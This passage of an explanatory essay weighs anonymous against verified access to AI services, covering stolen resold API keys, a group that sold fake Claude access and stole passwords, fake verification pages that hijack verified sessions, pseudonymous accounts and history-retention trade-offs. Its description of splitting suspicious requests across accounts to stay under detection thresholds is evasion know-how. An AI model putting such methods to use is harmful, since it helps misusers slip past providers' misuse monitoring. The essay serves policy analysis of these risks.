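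Stolen and resold access has drawbacks for the abuser, since the owner may notice and cancel the key and the seller may be dishonest. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' passwords. These risks might deter someone with a single dangerous question and no criminal contacts. They would also deter a journalist or a patient who only wants privacy, and who is much less likely to consider using a stolen key. If AI companies ended anonymous access altogether, criminals would still have some through stolen and resold keys, while most other people would lose it.

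### The case for anonymity and a middle course

Defenders of anonymous access can also point out that amplification helps everyone. A tenant fighting an eviction or an employee who suspects fraud could get hours of skilled help for a few dollars, and might not dare to ask for it under a legal name. If misusers really were as rare as one in 100,000, excluding anonymous customers would turn away nearly 100,000 other people for every misuser it stopped. These benefits should be counted along with the harm, though they don't settle the matter, since misusers may be more common among people who choose anonymity, and one misuser could do more harm than all the other customers do good.

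They can also argue that a verified name doesn't always belong to the person using the account. The gang that targeted the AI companies also ran fake verification pages for other online services. Victims completed a real identity check on these pages. The gang passed the check to the real service and captured the verified session. An investigator who looked up the account would find the victim's name.

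Pseudonymous accounts are an obvious compromise. The Tor Project recommends something similar to chat networks that now ban whole exit relays, suggesting that they admit people based on "some property of the human (such as a password they know)" instead of how their traffic arrives.

An AI company could let a customer sign up through Tor under an invented name and pay in advance. The company would see all her requests under one account, so it could combine weak evidence from several of them, as in the example above. If it banned her, she would lose her remaining balance.

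Pseudonymous accounts would restore much of what unlinkable access takes away, but a careful misuser could still split a project across several accounts. Someone who spread 200 suspicious requests over ten accounts would leave only 20 on each, with odds of 1 to 15,000. The company would have to make each account costly enough to discourage this. Pseudonymous accounts also wouldn't help when a single answer is dangerous, because there would be no history to examine.

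For this reason, Anthropic argues that pseudonyms won't be enough in advanced biology. Its filters can't detect a scientist's intent when the same experiment could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The company wants to offer its most capable biology help only to people whose accounts and institutions it can check, and to keep enough data to notice misuse. A defender of anonymous access could accept this for a few dangerous subjects and still want pseudonymous accounts for everything else.

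The company would also have to decide how long to keep each customer's history. A long history helps it recognize misuse spread over many weeks, but also makes an honest customer easier to identify from what she has written. Suppose a misuser sends two suspicious requests a day. If the company kept everything, after 100 days it would have 200 requests, and the odds that this customer was a misuser would be 1,900 to 1. If it deleted requests after 30 days, it would never have more than 60, and the odds would never rise above about 1 to 330.

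The company could instead delete the conversations and keep only a running score of how suspicious they were. Evidence would still accumulate from one conversation to the next, and a thief or government that obtained the records would learn much less about what the customer had asked. But if the score was wrong and she lost her account, she would have no conversations to point to in her defense.
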